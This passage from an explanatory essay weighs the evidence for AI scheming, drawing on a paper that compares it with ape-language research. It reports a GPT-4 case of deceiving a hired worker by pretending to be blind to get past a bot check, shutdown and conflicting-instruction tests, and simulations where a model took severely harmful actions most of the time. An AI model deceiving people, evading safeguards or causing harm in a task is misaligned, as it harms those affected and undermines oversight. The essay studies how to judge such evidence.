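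Investigators in both cases could rerun the models under altered conditions, but many claims about AI misconduct rest on much less evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Her teachers were thrilled, but they hadn't worked out how often two signs would fit the scene by chance. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded all his sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

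Summerfield and colleagues see the same risk in a well-known story about GPT-4, which reportedly hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and operated the browser. Other experiments give a model two conflicting instructions and treat its wavering as sinister. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing these with a harmless version. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver in the same way when it learns that another is better, and nobody would consider that dangerous. Google DeepMind's shutdown test was in effect a control of this kind, since it removed the conflicting instructions but kept the off switch.

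They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire from one invented scenario, but a weaker reason to avoid talk of beliefs and desires altogether. If a model plays much the same character with nearly everyone who uses it, people need to know what that character tends to want, whether or not there is an actor behind it.

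Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour have a reply to the complaint about anecdotes. Somebody who claims that a model never does a certain thing is wrong if it does it once, so one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim. Rare conduct also adds up. A model that does something harmful once in a thousand runs will do it about a thousand times in a million, yet the chance that a test of 1,000 runs would miss it completely is

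0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so even Gemini's perfect record of compliance can't exclude a rate like that.

Summerfield and colleagues answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only a pattern of calls can show which. They also argue that high stakes don't justify accepting weaker evidence. Both points seem right, but neither is a reason to ignore the incident. An airline can ground a plane because of one unexplained warning light without concluding that the engine is faulty. The developer can likewise restrict a model after one serious incident without deciding what the model was trying to do.

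Incidents may also be rare because models seldom have the opportunity to cause them. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents of this severity, but very few of those transcripts can have involved a model with orders to attack, an open connection and no safeguards. When Anthropic simulated the main features of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.
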